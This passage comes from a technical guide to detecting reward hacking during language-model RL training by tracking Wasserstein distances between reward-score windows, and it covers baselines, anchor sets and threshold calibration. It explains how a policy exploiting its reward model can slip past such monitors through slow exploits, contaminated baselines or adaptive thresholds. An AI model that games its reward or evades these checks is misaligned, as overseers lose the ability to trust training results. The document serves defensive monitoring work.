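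Scores can also depend on earlier scores, for instance when training prompts are ordered by difficulty. *Wasserstein-Based Test for Empirical Measure Convergence of Dependent Sequences* (Yordanov and Hristov, 2026) extends the large-sample theory to this case. Its method records whether each observation lies at or below each value on a grid, estimates how these outcomes correlate over time, and then simulates the distances that would occur without a change.

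The theory requires two sequences that are independent of each other and whose distributions stay constant. Consecutive windows from a single training run meet neither condition exactly, so the method is better suited to repeated scoring of a frozen policy.

Successive distances also depend on each other. If a window of 1,000 scores moves forward by 100, 90% of its contents stay the same, so one unlucky batch can keep the distance high for ten calculations in a row. Ten consecutive alarms from overlapping windows are therefore much weaker evidence of a shift than ten alarms from separate windows.

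### Dilution and detection delay

Just after a change, most of the current window still consists of old scores. If a fraction a of the window follows the new distribution and the rest follows the baseline, then at every value t

F_current(t) − F_baseline(t) = a × (F_new(t) − F_baseline(t)).

When a fraction a of the window is new, the area between the curves, and therefore W1, is a times its full value. Cheng and colleagues prove this as a large-sample result for adjacent windows of independent data, and in their simulations windows of around 100 values already come close to it. KS also scales with a. Measures based on squared differences grow with a², so they react more slowly at first. When a fifth of the window is new, W1 has reached 20% of its full value, but a squared measure has reached only 4%.

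Ignoring noise, the number of new scores needed for an alarm is

window size × threshold / full distance.

With a threshold of 0.1 standard deviations, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations triggers the alarm once 200 of the 1,000 scores in the window come from after the shift. A shift smaller than the threshold triggers the alarm only through noise.

For an exploit that raises 2% of scores by 10 standard deviations, the full distance is 0.2, and the same monitor needs 500 new scores. Only about ten of them would come from the exploit, so the actual delay would vary a lot from run to run.

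A gradual change takes longer to detect than a sudden one. Suppose the mean rises steadily by 0.5 over 1,000 scores. After k new scores, their average rise is 0.0005 × k/2, and they fill k/1,000 of the window. The product of these two values reaches 0.1 after about 632 scores, compared with 200 for the sudden shift. By then, the newest scores are 0.32 above the baseline.

A short window fills with new scores quickly, but its distance estimate is noisy. With 100 scores in each window, the noise floor of 0.18 is well above a threshold of 0.1, so false alarms would be almost constant. The threshold has to rise as the window shrinks. For illustration, the table sets it at twice the noise floor, assuming independent normal scores and a baseline as large as the current window.

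| Scores per window | Noise floor | Threshold | New scores needed for a shift of 0.5 | New scores needed for a shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 73 | No alarm expected |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.12 | 230 | 576 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 728 | 1,821 |

The shortest window detects the large shift soonest but misses the small one. A monitor could run both a short and a long window with little extra computation, though each adds false alarms. Correlated scores make the trade-off worse. With 8 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the threshold for a window of 1,000 would be 0.19, and detecting a shift of 0.5 would take about 390 new scores instead of 230.

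These delays are short in a large training run. If each step samples eight responses to each of 64 prompts, it produces 512 scores, so a delay of 390 scores lasts less than one step. But a very long window could miss a temporary exploit. *Wasserstein-based identification of metastable states in time series data* (2026) warns that a window much longer than the typical time between changes will contain several changes without detecting any.

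Filtering can reduce the noise without a longer window. When two adjacent windows slide past a sudden change, W1 rises and falls linearly, forming a triangle. Cheng and colleagues smoothed the sequence of distances with a filter of that shape. In their simulations with 100 values per window, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.78 to 0.89. However, the filter also uses distances from after the change, so it suits a later review of a run better than an early alarm.

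### Several reward components at once

Some training runs score each response on several qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. Computing a separate W1 for each score is simplest, but it misses changes in how the scores relate to each other. For example, if the correlation between two scores falls from 0.8 to 0 when the policy finds an exploit, but each score's own distribution stays the same, both W1 values stay at zero.

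The sliced Wasserstein distance can detect this change. It combines the components into one number using random weights, computes the ordinary one-dimensional distance, and averages the results over many sets of weights. In the example, equal weights give a distance of 0.27, assuming normal scores. Averaging weakens some signals, so it makes sense to compute W1 for each component as well. If one of four components rises by 0.5 and the others stay the same, the sliced distance is about 0.21, while W1 for that component is 0.5. Each component should first be divided by its baseline standard deviation, or the one with the largest scale will dominate.

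Nguyen combined slicing with quantile sketches and tested the method on motion-capture recordings of four people, each of whom switched from bending to throwing. It detected the switch after 10 to 50 samples, compared with 49 to 100 for a sliding window of 100 samples. Four recordings are a small test, and a person's movements change far more abruptly than a policy usually does.

Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability*, split one sliding window into an older and a newer half. They compute a sliced distance between the halves and continually update the threshold using the distances along individual directions. On average, this produced at least 48% fewer false positives than the methods they compared it with. They caution that the threshold doesn't guarantee a particular false alarm rate, partly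 because the windows overlap. Their theory also assumes high-dimensional data, and a reward with three or four components is far from that.

*Beyond Euclidean Summaries* (Zeng, Huang and Chen, 2026) treats each batch as a single observation. It computes an average distribution from earlier batches, then records how the points of that average must move to match each new batch. When the reward is a single score, this record is the difference between the new and average quantiles at every level, so it keeps the direction of each move, which W1 discards. The method raises an alarm when the pattern of movement is unusual compared with earlier batches. The paper assumes that observations within a batch are independent, but a threshold based on whole batches should still account for much of the correlation between responses to the same prompt, because the earlier batches contain it too.

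They compared detection delays after setting every method to the same false alarm rate. Their method did well when a small fraction of counts jumped to a fixed high value, which resembles a rare exploit with a large reward. They found Hotelling's T², a standard test based on averages, more efficient for simple shifts in the mean.

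## Choosing the baseline window

The baseline window defines what the monitor treats as normal, so the choice of baseline can determine whether the same recent scores trigger an alarm. Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2019) call such a baseline the reference group in *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper*, and assume that it represents the current normal behaviour of a data stream. Calculating W1 does not test that assumption, which is hard to defend while the policy is still learning.

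### Three sources of a reward shift

A reward score depends on the prompt, the policy that responds to it and the reward model that scores the response. A change in any of them can shift the distribution of scores. The prompts change when developers order the training data by difficulty or add a new dataset. The policy changes at every training step. The reward model changes when developers retrain it or, if it is another company's language model, when that company updates it.

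DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a page of software documentation, makes a similar distinction for classifiers. It separates covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relationship to the labels does not, from concept drift, where only that relationship changes. A reward model's inputs are prompts and responses, so new prompts or a new policy resemble covariate shift, while a retrained reward model resembles concept drift.

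A change in the prompts alone can produce a large W1. Suppose half of the baseline prompts are hard and half are easy. Scores are equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 on hard prompts and 4, 5 or 6 on easy ones, so the mean is 3.5. If only a quarter of later prompts are hard and the policy handles each kind as before, the mean rises to 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.25. No quantile falls, so W1 equals the rise in the mean, which is 0.75, or 0.44 baseline standard deviations. The noise floor for two windows of 1,000 scores is only about 0.05 standard deviations.

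When the share of one kind of prompt changes and nothing else does, W1 equals the change in share multiplied by the distance between the two kinds' score distributions. Here that is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. A change in the prompts can also hide a change in the policy. If a worse policy had lowered every score in the later window by 0.75, the mean would be back at 3.5 and W1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

The monitor can remove the effect of the prompts by weighting the scores to restore the original mix. Each hard-prompt score in the later window counts 0.5/0.25 = 2 times and each easy-prompt score 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 times. If the policy hasn't changed, the weighted W1 is 0. Unequal weights add some noise, so in this example 1,000 weighted scores are about as precise as 750 unweighted ones. Weighting also works only for categories that the log records, and only if the current window includes prompts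 from each. A cleaner method is to have the policy respond to the same fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, though this requires generating extra responses.

The monitor can also compute a separate distance for each category, which helps when a change affects only one of them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a drop in quality within one topic and tracked average scores from a language model judge. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop at each of three sampling rates, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

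The same dilution affects W1. If scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations in one of six equally common topics, the pooled W1 is 0.083, which is 1.4 times the noise floor for 1,000 scores. Within the affected topic, W1 is 0.5, about 3.5 times the higher noise floor for its 167 scores. However, measuring each topic separately means monitoring six distances, each of which can raise a false alarm.

### The anchor set

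An anchor set is a fixed set of stored prompts and responses that the current reward model rescores at intervals to check whether the model has changed. New prompts and a new policy can't affect these scores because the text stays the same. If a frozen reward model runs on the developers' own machines, the new scores should match the old ones to within rounding error. A larger difference suggests that someone has changed the model or the software around it, such as the template that formats its input.

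Li tested anchors with human ratings on two real changes to a judge. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the other, the same model received stricter scoring instructions. On a dataset of assistant responses scored from 0 to 1, the new model changed the average score for each of five qualities by at most 0.072. The stricter instructions lowered the average helpfulness score by 0.152.

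Anchor scores need to be compared response by response, because the average and W1 can both stay almost the same when the reward model's ranking of responses changes. In Li's experiment, replacing the old model with the new one lowered the average correctness score by only 0.008, but the two models gave the same score to just 70% of the responses. The average absolute change per response would reveal such a difference. The difference matters in training because the policy learns from which responses score higher than others.

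Detection also depends on the number of anchors and how often they are rescored. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, Li's method detected the new model in 4 of 60 simulated runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, it detected the change in all 60. Li's monitor scored one randomly chosen anchor at a time to limit the cost of calling a strong judge. Developers who run their own reward model can usually rescore the whole set, which removes the noise from sampling anchors.

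Slow anchor checks can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. Li simulated a judge whose scores suddenly dropped by 0.25. With the smaller anchor budget, the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the main monitor raised its alarm long before the anchors revealed the change. With the larger budget, it attributed the drop to the judge in all 60. It therefore makes sense to rescore the anchors as soon as a reward alarm goes off, before anyone looks for a cause in the policy.

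The two checks together separate the three sources when only one of them has changed:

| What changed | W1 after restoring the prompt mix | Anchor scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Near the noise floor | Same |
| Policy | High if the policy's scores have shifted | Same |
| Reward model | Usually high | Different |

If the anchors have changed, the policy may have changed as well. In that case, Li's method reports only a judge change, because the main alarm is no longer reliable. A reward monitor can also rescore the baseline responses with the current reward model and recompute W1.

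Anchors can miss a change that affects only a few kinds of response, as Li notes for a judge that changes on a single topic, such as code. Old anchors are especially risky in training, because a retrained reward model might score them as before but score the policy's newest responses differently. Adding recent responses to the set reduces this risk. Some of these responses should have human ratings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that over-optimisation is hard to detect without labelled data from the regions the policy is exploring.

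Stable anchor scores show that the reward model hasn't changed, but the policy may still be exploiting it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this as a known problem of ordinary RLHF, where the reward model stays fixed throughout.

### Four baselines compared

The scores of the starting policy, frozen before training begins, are the simplest baseline. Many training pipelines already collect similar scores to put rewards on a common scale. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) ran the initial model on all the training prompts and used the mean and standard deviation of its rewards to normalise later ones. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code for RLHF normalises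 rewards with statistics from a calibration dataset. A monitor would need to keep the individual scores as well as their mean and standard deviation.

A second option is to freeze a window from a later period in which people read the responses and judged that high scores reflected real quality. W1 then measures the distance from a state that people have checked. This baseline misses any exploit the readers overlooked, and it goes out of date as the policy improves.

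A rolling baseline uses the scores from just before the current window. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses one for normalisation, keeping a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. In drift detection, one version of the test in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) slides two adjacent windows along the stream together.

The last option is to compare a run's scores with those at the same training step in earlier runs that people judged clean. Kumar, Koehn and Khudanpur (2021) used a related method for machine translation in *Learning Feature Weights using Reward Modeling for Denoising Parallel Corpora*. Their reward was the improvement in a translation system after each update, which shrinks as training goes on. To remove that trend, they trained three ordinary systems at the same time and subtracted the average reward of those systems at each step.

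Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and ordinary learning raises all of them by 0.01 per step. The table compares the four baselines by their W1 at step 200, ignoring noise, under ordinary learning and two kinds of exploit. The sudden exploit adds 0.5 to every score just before the current window begins. The slow exploit adds 0.002 per step from the start.

| Baseline | Learning only | Learning and sudden exploit | Learning and slow exploit |
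|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Checked window at step 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Rolling window, 5 steps earlier | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Step 200 in earlier clean runs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With a frozen baseline, any run that learns must eventually trigger an alarm. W1 is at least as large as the change in mean reward, so it reaches the threshold by the time the mean has risen by the threshold amount. With a threshold of 0.1, this takes roughly ten steps from the starting policy. A threshold above the expected total gain of 2.0 would prevent this alarm but would also hide exploits. At step 100, ordinary learning accounts for a distance of 1.0, so an exploit that suddenly added 0.5 to the mean reward would raise the distance only to 1.5, which is below the threshold.

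A rolling baseline can miss a gradual rise in reward. When reward rises steadily, W1 is the rate of increase multiplied by the number of steps between the windows. At 0.01 per step, reward rises by 2.0 over 200 steps, but W1 between windows five steps apart is only 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the monitor would not raise an alarm at any point, whether the rise came from learning or from an exploit. Placing the baseline 50 steps back would raise W1 to 0.5, enough for an alarm, but the monitor would also flag any run that learns at this rate.

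With a rolling baseline, the distance also stops showing a sudden change once both windows contain only the new scores. If each window covers five steps, the distance returns to its usual level ten steps after a sudden exploit begins. The exploit continues but is now treated as normal, so the operator needs a permanent record of past alarms.

A growing baseline falls between the frozen and rolling kinds. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes it as a window whose starting point stays fixed while new data are added. In the example, the average score in a baseline that had grown for 200 steps would be 1.0 below the current scores, so a comparison with it would show only half of the rise.

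Counting consecutive rises in the mean is another way to look for slow change, but noise easily breaks the sequence. By default, rlwatch issues its drift warning when the mean reward moves in the same direction for 50 consecutive steps and by more than 0.1 in total. If each step in the example produces 512 independent scores, the mean of one step has a standard error of 0.044. This is much larger than the true rise of 0.01 per step, so the observed mean would fall in about 44% of steps. A sequence of 50 rises would almost never occur, even though the true mean rises by 0.5 over those steps.

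Earlier clean runs give the clearest separation in the table, but only because the example assumes that ordinary learning is identical in every run. In practice, three clean runs might have gained 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3 by step 200. They differ from each other by 0.3 to 0.6, so a distance of 0.4 from one of them would be unremarkable. The noise floor doesn't include this variation between runs. A harmless run that learned 20% faster than average would also be 0.4 ahead by step 200.

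Comparing a run with earlier runs judged clean requires the same prompts, reward model and training settings, and few developers can afford several full copies of a large run. The comparison also can't reveal an exploit that every earlier run learned at the same pace if the people who judged those runs didn't notice it.

These baselines fail in different ways, so it can help to use more than one. A starting-policy baseline measures the total movement, a rolling baseline detects sudden changes, and earlier runs, if available, show how much of the movement is normal.

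### Warm-up and contamination

Many monitors ignore the beginning of a stream. Calikus and colleagues call this the probationary period, during which the detector fills its reference group and issues no anomaly scores. In training, a warm-up also skips the early phase, when rewards tend to rise quickly. rlwatch skips 50 steps by default when checking for drift in the mean, and its documentation recommends 100 or 200 if the reward legitimately improves for longer.

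A warm-up delays the alarm from a frozen baseline but doesn't prevent it. In the example, a baseline taken at step 50 includes the first 0.5 of the gain, but the distance still reaches 1.5 by step 200. The monitor also can't raise an alarm during the warm-up, and any exploit the policy learns in that time becomes part of the baseline.

This contamination shrinks later distances. If a share c of the baseline and a share a of the current window come from the same exploit, W1 is |a − c| times its full value. For example, an exploit that raises 2% of current scores by 10 standard deviations gives a W1 of 0.2 against a clean baseline. If it already appears in 1% of the baseline, W1 is 0.1. The extreme scores also increase the baseline's standard deviation from 1 to 1.41, so the normalised distance is only 0.07. If developers later fix the exploit, W1 will rise from zero as the scores return to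 normal, which could trigger an alarm about an improvement.

Reading a sample of baseline responses helps, but rare exploits are easy to miss. If 2% of responses use an exploit, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The reader must also recognise the exploit. When an exploit produces very high scores, reading the highest-scoring responses first makes it more likely to be found.

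Automatic filtering is riskier. Calikus and colleagues propose a sampling scheme that accounts for anomalies when it updates the reference group. For rewards, a filter that excluded unusually high scores could remove the policy's best legitimate responses along with the exploits. The baseline would then be too narrow, and ordinary good responses could trigger alarms.

The starting policy is usually the least contaminated source of baseline data, because training has not yet optimised it against the current reward model. It can still inherit an exploit from an earlier model, as happened with the mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models.

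### Resetting after a reward model changes

Some training methods change the reward model on purpose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) retrains it on the policy's outputs, then trains the policy again. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model after a set number of policy updates, giving more weight to labelled responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), the reward model adapts continually during PPO training.

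Every change to the reward model makes the stored baseline scores obsolete, so the log should keep the baseline responses themselves for the new model to rescore. Suppose the baseline responses averaged 3.0 under the old model and average 4.2 under the new one, while the policy's current responses average 4.5 under the new one. The average has risen by 1.5, of which 1.2 comes from the new reward model, as measured on the baseline responses, and 0.3 from the change in the policy. The monitor should compare the current scores with the rescored baseline and recompute the baseline's standard deviation from its new scores. If the reward model adapts continually, the monitor must repeat this process each time it computes W1.

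Rescoring the old responses is better than replacing them with recent ones, because replacement hides slow change. If developers retrained the reward model every 50 steps and started a new baseline each time, a rise of 0.01 per step would never produce a distance above 0.5, even though the reward would have risen by 2.0 after 200 steps. Replacement makes sense after people have checked the recent responses, but the old baseline is still worth keeping for comparison. The WATCH procedure of Faber and colleagues resets the baseline automatically after every alarm, without having people check the responses first.

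### Monitoring a deployed policy

A frozen baseline is far more reasonable once training has ended. If the policy and the reward model are both fixed, the distribution of scores should stay the same unless the prompts or the environment change. While those conditions hold, W1 stays near the noise floor, and the same baseline can be used for months.

Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a trained agent's rewards in simulated control tasks as a reference. They then changed features such as gravity or the agent's mass and tested how quickly different methods detected a fall in reward. They distinguish this problem from changes during training partly by time scale. Training may take millions of episodes, but an operator may need to detect a fault in a deployed agent within tens of episodes, or even within one.

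Even a fixed agent's rewards can vary in a regular pattern. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the average reward and its variance changed during each 1,000-step episode, and rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. Comparing the start of a new episode with a baseline drawn from whole episodes could therefore show a shift when nothing was wrong. Greenberg and Mannor's method instead uses the average reward at each point in the episode and the correlations between points. They used up to 10,000 reference episodes and found that 300 gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

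Prompts to deployed language models follow similar patterns. Hinder and colleagues call the return of old distributions, for instance with the seasons, reoccurring drift. If people ask more work questions on weekdays, a baseline collected only on weekdays could raise an alarm every weekend. A baseline that covers several full weeks, or a separate one for each day of the week, avoids this.

A fixed policy can't learn a new exploit, but certain prompts may trigger one it already has. If those prompts become more common, the share of exploitative responses rises even though neither the policy nor the reward model has changed. Restoring the original prompt mix would remove this shift from W1, so an operator should also check the unadjusted distance and read the responses to the prompts that have become more frequent.

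## Setting the threshold

Monitoring packages come with default thresholds, so an operator can switch on a drift alarm without choosing one. Their false alarm rate depends heavily on window size. An operator can do better by estimating a threshold from the monitor's own data, but the estimate has to account for correlated scores and the many checks in a training run.

### Software defaults

By default, Evidently AI's software reports drift when the normalised Wasserstein distance reaches 0.1. For datasets of up to 1,000 entries, it runs a KS test instead and reports drift when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed.

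The software also uses 0.1 as the default for PSI, KL divergence and several other measures, although their scales differ. If normally distributed scores all rise by the same amount, W1 reaches 0.1 when the rise is 0.1 standard deviations, while KL divergence reaches 0.1 when the rise is 0.45 standard deviations. The documentation gives no derivation of 0.1, which looks like a convenient round number.

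The table shows roughly how often a threshold of 0.1 would cause a false alarm in a single check. The rates apply when the scores are independent and normally distributed and the distance is divided by the baseline standard deviation.

| Scores in each window | Noise floor | False alarm rate per check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | Over 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | About 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | Practically zero |

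An operator who overrides the default and uses W1 on windows of 100 would therefore get almost constant alarms. Even with windows of 1,000, if there are 8 responses per prompt and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the noise floor rises to about 0.10 and the false alarm rate to roughly 40%. With 10,000 independent scores, the threshold is needlessly high, because the monitor would not flag a shift of 0.05, which is well above the noise.

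The Wasserstein detector in DataEval applies its threshold to a ratio instead of a distance. It first measures the distance between a training set and a validation set from the same distribution, which shows how large the distance is without drift. It then divides the distance between the training set and the current data by this baseline, and reports drift when the ratio exceeds 1.4.

This ratio depends on the sample sizes. Suppose there are 10,000 training scores, 1,000 validation scores and 250 current scores, all from the same normal distribution. The expected distance is about 1.29 × √(1/10,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.043 standard deviations for the validation scores and 1.29 × √(1/10,000 + 1/250) = 0.083 for the current scores. The ratio is therefore about 1.9 even with no shift, and the detector would usually raise an alarm.

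A validation set of 250 scores would bring the expected ratio close to 1, but the ratio would still exceed 1.4 roughly a quarter of the time because both distances are noisy. The detector also computes the validation distance only once, so an unusually small value would make it oversensitive from then on. Averaging the distance over many validation samples of that size would fix this.

rlwatch raises alerts when the reward variance reaches three and six times its baseline, which is measured over the first 20 steps after the warm-up. Sampling noise alone would almost never triple the variance of several hundred normally distributed scores. With pass/fail rewards, however, the variance depends on the pass rate. If 2% of responses pass in the baseline, the variance triples when the pass rate reaches about 6% and is six times as high at about 14%, so ordinary learning could trigger both alerts.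 If 50% pass in the baseline, the variance is already at its maximum and neither alert can occur. The documentation suggests a higher multiplier for sparse pass/fail rewards, which would prevent some false alarms in the first case but wouldn't help in the second.

No published test appears to compare any of these defaults with known cases of reward hacking.

### Estimating a threshold from the data

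To calibrate a threshold, the operator chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, estimates how the distance varies when nothing has changed, and sets the threshold at the matching quantile, such as the 95th percentile for a 5% rate. For large samples of independent, normally distributed scores, the 95th percentile is about 1.6 times the noise floor, and a threshold of twice the noise floor gives a false alarm rate of about 1%.

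Reward scores are rarely independent or exactly normal, so the operator needs a method that works with the actual scores. A permutation test is the most common one:

1. Pool the scores from the baseline and current windows.
2. Shuffle them and split them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute W1 between the groups.
4. Repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile of the distances as the threshold.

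If nothing has changed, every way of splitting the pool is equally likely, so the real distance should exceed the threshold in about 5% of checks. Suppose the baseline scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the current scores are 4, 5 and 9, which gives a W1 of 4. There are 20 ways to split these six scores into two groups of three. Only the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped give a distance this large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With only three scores in each window, the p-value can never be as low as 5%, however far apart the windows are.

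Shuffling individual scores breaks the link between responses to the same prompt, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. For two windows of 1,000 scores, the threshold would be about 0.094 standard deviations. If the windows contain different prompts and the scores are correlated as in the example above, that threshold is too low, and a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate would raise a false alarm in nearly half of all checks.

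A permutation test should move all the responses to a prompt together. If the same prompts appear in both windows, the test should instead decide at random, for each prompt, whether to swap its baseline responses with its current ones. This keeps the differences between easy and hard prompts out of the noise estimate.

A bootstrap draws whole prompts at random, with replacement, from only the baseline data to create a simulated baseline and a simulated current window, then measures the distance between them. Both windows have to be simulated because comparing a simulated current window with the original baseline leaves out the baseline's sampling error. For windows of equal size, this makes the distances too small by a factor of about 1.4.

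The operator can also measure the distances of real windows that people have judged clean. Suppose there are 19 such windows and the next one is also clean. If the 20 windows are interchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest distance. A threshold at the largest of the 19 distances therefore gives a false alarm rate of 1 in 20, or 5%. A rate of 1% requires 99 clean windows.

This approach makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. When the windows come from several clean training runs, it accounts for differences between runs, which resampling a single baseline can't reproduce. But the windows need to be interchangeable, so they should come from the same stage of each run.

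### Thresholds from mathematical bounds

A mathematical bound can also limit the false alarm rate, without resampling. Li and Martínez (2020) use one in *High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations* to detect attacks on a control system's sensors. Their monitor compares recent errors in the system's predictions of its sensor readings with a stored benchmark of normal errors.

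The method relies on the triangle inequality. The distance between the benchmark and the current window can't exceed the benchmark's distance from the true distribution plus the current window's distance from it. A published theorem limits each of these. For single-variable data and samples that aren't very small, the limit is

√(log(c₁/β) / (c₂N)),

where N is the number of samples, β is the permitted probability of exceeding the limit, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the distribution.

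Li and Martínez used 1,000 benchmark samples, 100 current samples and a target false alarm rate of 5%. They allowed the benchmark a 1% chance of exceeding its limit, which leaves about 4% for the current window. With constants of 1.84 million and 12.5, the limits are 0.039 for the benchmark and 0.119 for the current window, and the threshold is their sum, 0.158. In a simulation of 10,000 time steps without an attack, the false alarm rate was 3.68%.

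Most of this threshold comes from the small current window. Increasing the window to 1,000 samples would reduce the threshold to about 0.077. The threshold also depends on the two constants, which Li and Martínez chose to describe the noise in their simulated system. A developer would have to estimate them from reward scores and could get them wrong. The theorem assumes independent samples and a distribution without heavy tails, and the 5% applies to each check separately.

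Li and Martínez also calculate that an attacker who keeps the distribution of errors within 0.039 of the benchmark has at least a 96% chance of avoiding detection in any one check. A reward monitor is similarly unlikely to flag an exploit that changes the scores very little.

### A fixed threshold on e-commerce data

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, a study by the Turkish online retailer Trendyol and Istanbul Technical University, shows that an uncalibrated Wasserstein threshold can perform badly. The researchers compared a sliced Wasserstein distance, with its threshold fixed at 0.05, to other drift measures, first on images and then on a table from Trendyol's recommendation system.

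The image test included 60 comparisons in which nothing had changed, 30 on each of two standard datasets. The fixed threshold raised false alarms in 50% to 100% of them, depending on the sample size. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the noise floor stays above 0.05 until each window holds about 1,300 scores, so high false alarm rates are unsurprising in small samples. But the rate stayed at or above 50% even in larger samples, so noise on that scale can't fully explain the false alarms. A kernel-based measure with a permutation test had false alarm rates consistent with its 5% target at every sample size.

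The Trendyol table had about 137.5 million rows. The researchers divided it into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each with a fixed reference sample of 100,000 rows. They created an artificial yes/no label for each row and changed some of these labels from the 30th block onwards, in eight scenarios with different patterns and strengths of drift.

| | Sliced Wasserstein, fixed threshold | Kernel measure, calibrated threshold |
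|---|---|---|
| False alarms, all scenarios | 10.0% | 3.2% |
| Detections, strong drift | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Detections, weak drift | 9.5% to 16.7% | 0% |

In the weak scenarios, which changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the Wasserstein monitor raised an alarm about as often with drift as without it. The difference between the false alarm rates is uncertain. In a typical scenario, the rates are based on three false alarms and one, each out of 29 unchanged blocks, and their 95% confidence intervals, 3.6% to 26.4% and 0.6% to 17.2%, overlap.

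For the kernel measure, the researchers set the threshold slightly above the 99th percentile of the values in 29 unchanged blocks of one scenario. With only 29 values, this percentile lies close to the largest, so the expected false alarm rate is nearer to 1 in 30 than to 1 in 100. The researchers acknowledge that they calculated the reported false alarm rate of 3.2% partly from the same blocks they used to set the threshold.

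One of those 29 blocks wasn't clean. Its product collections were 19% larger on average than in the reference, and its similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower. The kernel measure there was about 20 times its usual value, and this block largely determined the threshold. Similarly, if one of a reward monitor's supposedly clean windows contains an exploit, the threshold could be set too high to detect that exploit later.

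The study also tested each column separately with a KS test, which raised an alarm in every block, including those that hadn't changed. Two columns of identification numbers differed between the reference sample and the blocks, producing a KS distance of about 0.20, compared with about 0.06 from the drift itself. The p-value threshold couldn't correct for this because the two samples came from different parts of the data. To avoid the same problem with rewards, the baseline and current responses should come from the same mix of prompts and use the same sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

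### Repeated checks

A 5% false alarm rate applies to each check, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks. For 20 independent checks, it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A monitor that checked every step of a 10,000-step run would raise about 500 false alarms on average.

Engineers often describe this problem with the average run length, the average number of checks until the first false alarm. For independent checks, it is 1 divided by the false alarm rate, so a 5% rate gives an average of 20 checks, and an average of 10,000 requires a rate of 0.01%. The average can be misleading because a few long quiet periods raise it. At a 5% rate, half of all monitors would raise a false alarm within 14 checks.

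The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false alarm rate for the whole run by the number of checks. For a total of 5% over 20 checks, each check gets 0.25%. The table shows approximate thresholds for windows of 1,000 independent normal scores.

| Checks in the run | Rate per check | Threshold in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.18 |

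Going from one check to 1,000 only doubles the threshold, because large distances quickly become very rare. But a threshold that is exceeded so rarely is harder to estimate from data. A permutation test needs about 20,000 shuffles to produce a p-value as low as 0.005%, and the method based on clean windows would need about 20,000 windows.

The correction works even when the checks are correlated, but it can then be stricter than necessary. Overlapping windows share most of their scores, so 1,000 checks on them give fewer separate chances of a false alarm than 1,000 checks on new data. Alpha-spending functions, which come from medical trials, divide the total false-alarm rate unevenly, for example by allowing more early in a run than late. Greenberg and Mannor note that these methods usually require independent or normal data.

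Requiring two alarms in a row also reduces false alarms. With a baseline as large as the current window, a 5% rate falls to roughly 1% when the two checks use separate windows. It would fall to 0.25% if the checks were independent, but they share a baseline, and an unusual baseline raises every later distance. A larger baseline would weaken this dependence.

The same problem affects other tests that run repeatedly. rlwatch can test at every step whether the rewards have split into two clusters, with a default p-value threshold of 0.05. Its documentation suggests 0.01 or 0.001 for stricter detection, but doesn't relate the choice to the length of the run.

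### Adaptive thresholds

An adaptive threshold changes with recent data, which can help when the normal amount of variation changes during a run. The method by Jacob and colleagues fits a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, to the distances along many random directions in the data and averages the fitted parameters over recent steps. It sets the threshold for the next step at a high quantile of the resulting distribution and raises an alarm if the new average distance exceeds it.

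One test of the method used streams of handwritten digits in which every image showed the same digit, so any alarm was false. With the threshold at the 95th percentile or higher, the method raised almost no false alarms. Lower thresholds produced more false alarms, and the number varied more between runs. On real data with changes, the method sometimes missed a change at the high thresholds and treated two separate periods as one.

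This method can't set a threshold for a single reward score. It fits a curve to the distances along random directions, and those distances vary only when the data have several components. For a single score, a simpler alternative is to set the threshold at a high percentile of, say, the last 100 distances.

Any threshold of this kind can also adapt to an exploit. If the exploit spreads slowly and the distances grow with it, the threshold rises too, and the monitor may never raise an alarm. A fixed upper limit would keep the threshold from rising indefinitely, but the operator would still have to choose that limit.

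### A test for falling rewards

Greenberg and Mannor's test for trained agents controls the false alarm rate over a whole monitoring period. It combines the rewards within an episode into a statistic and sets the threshold with a bootstrap.

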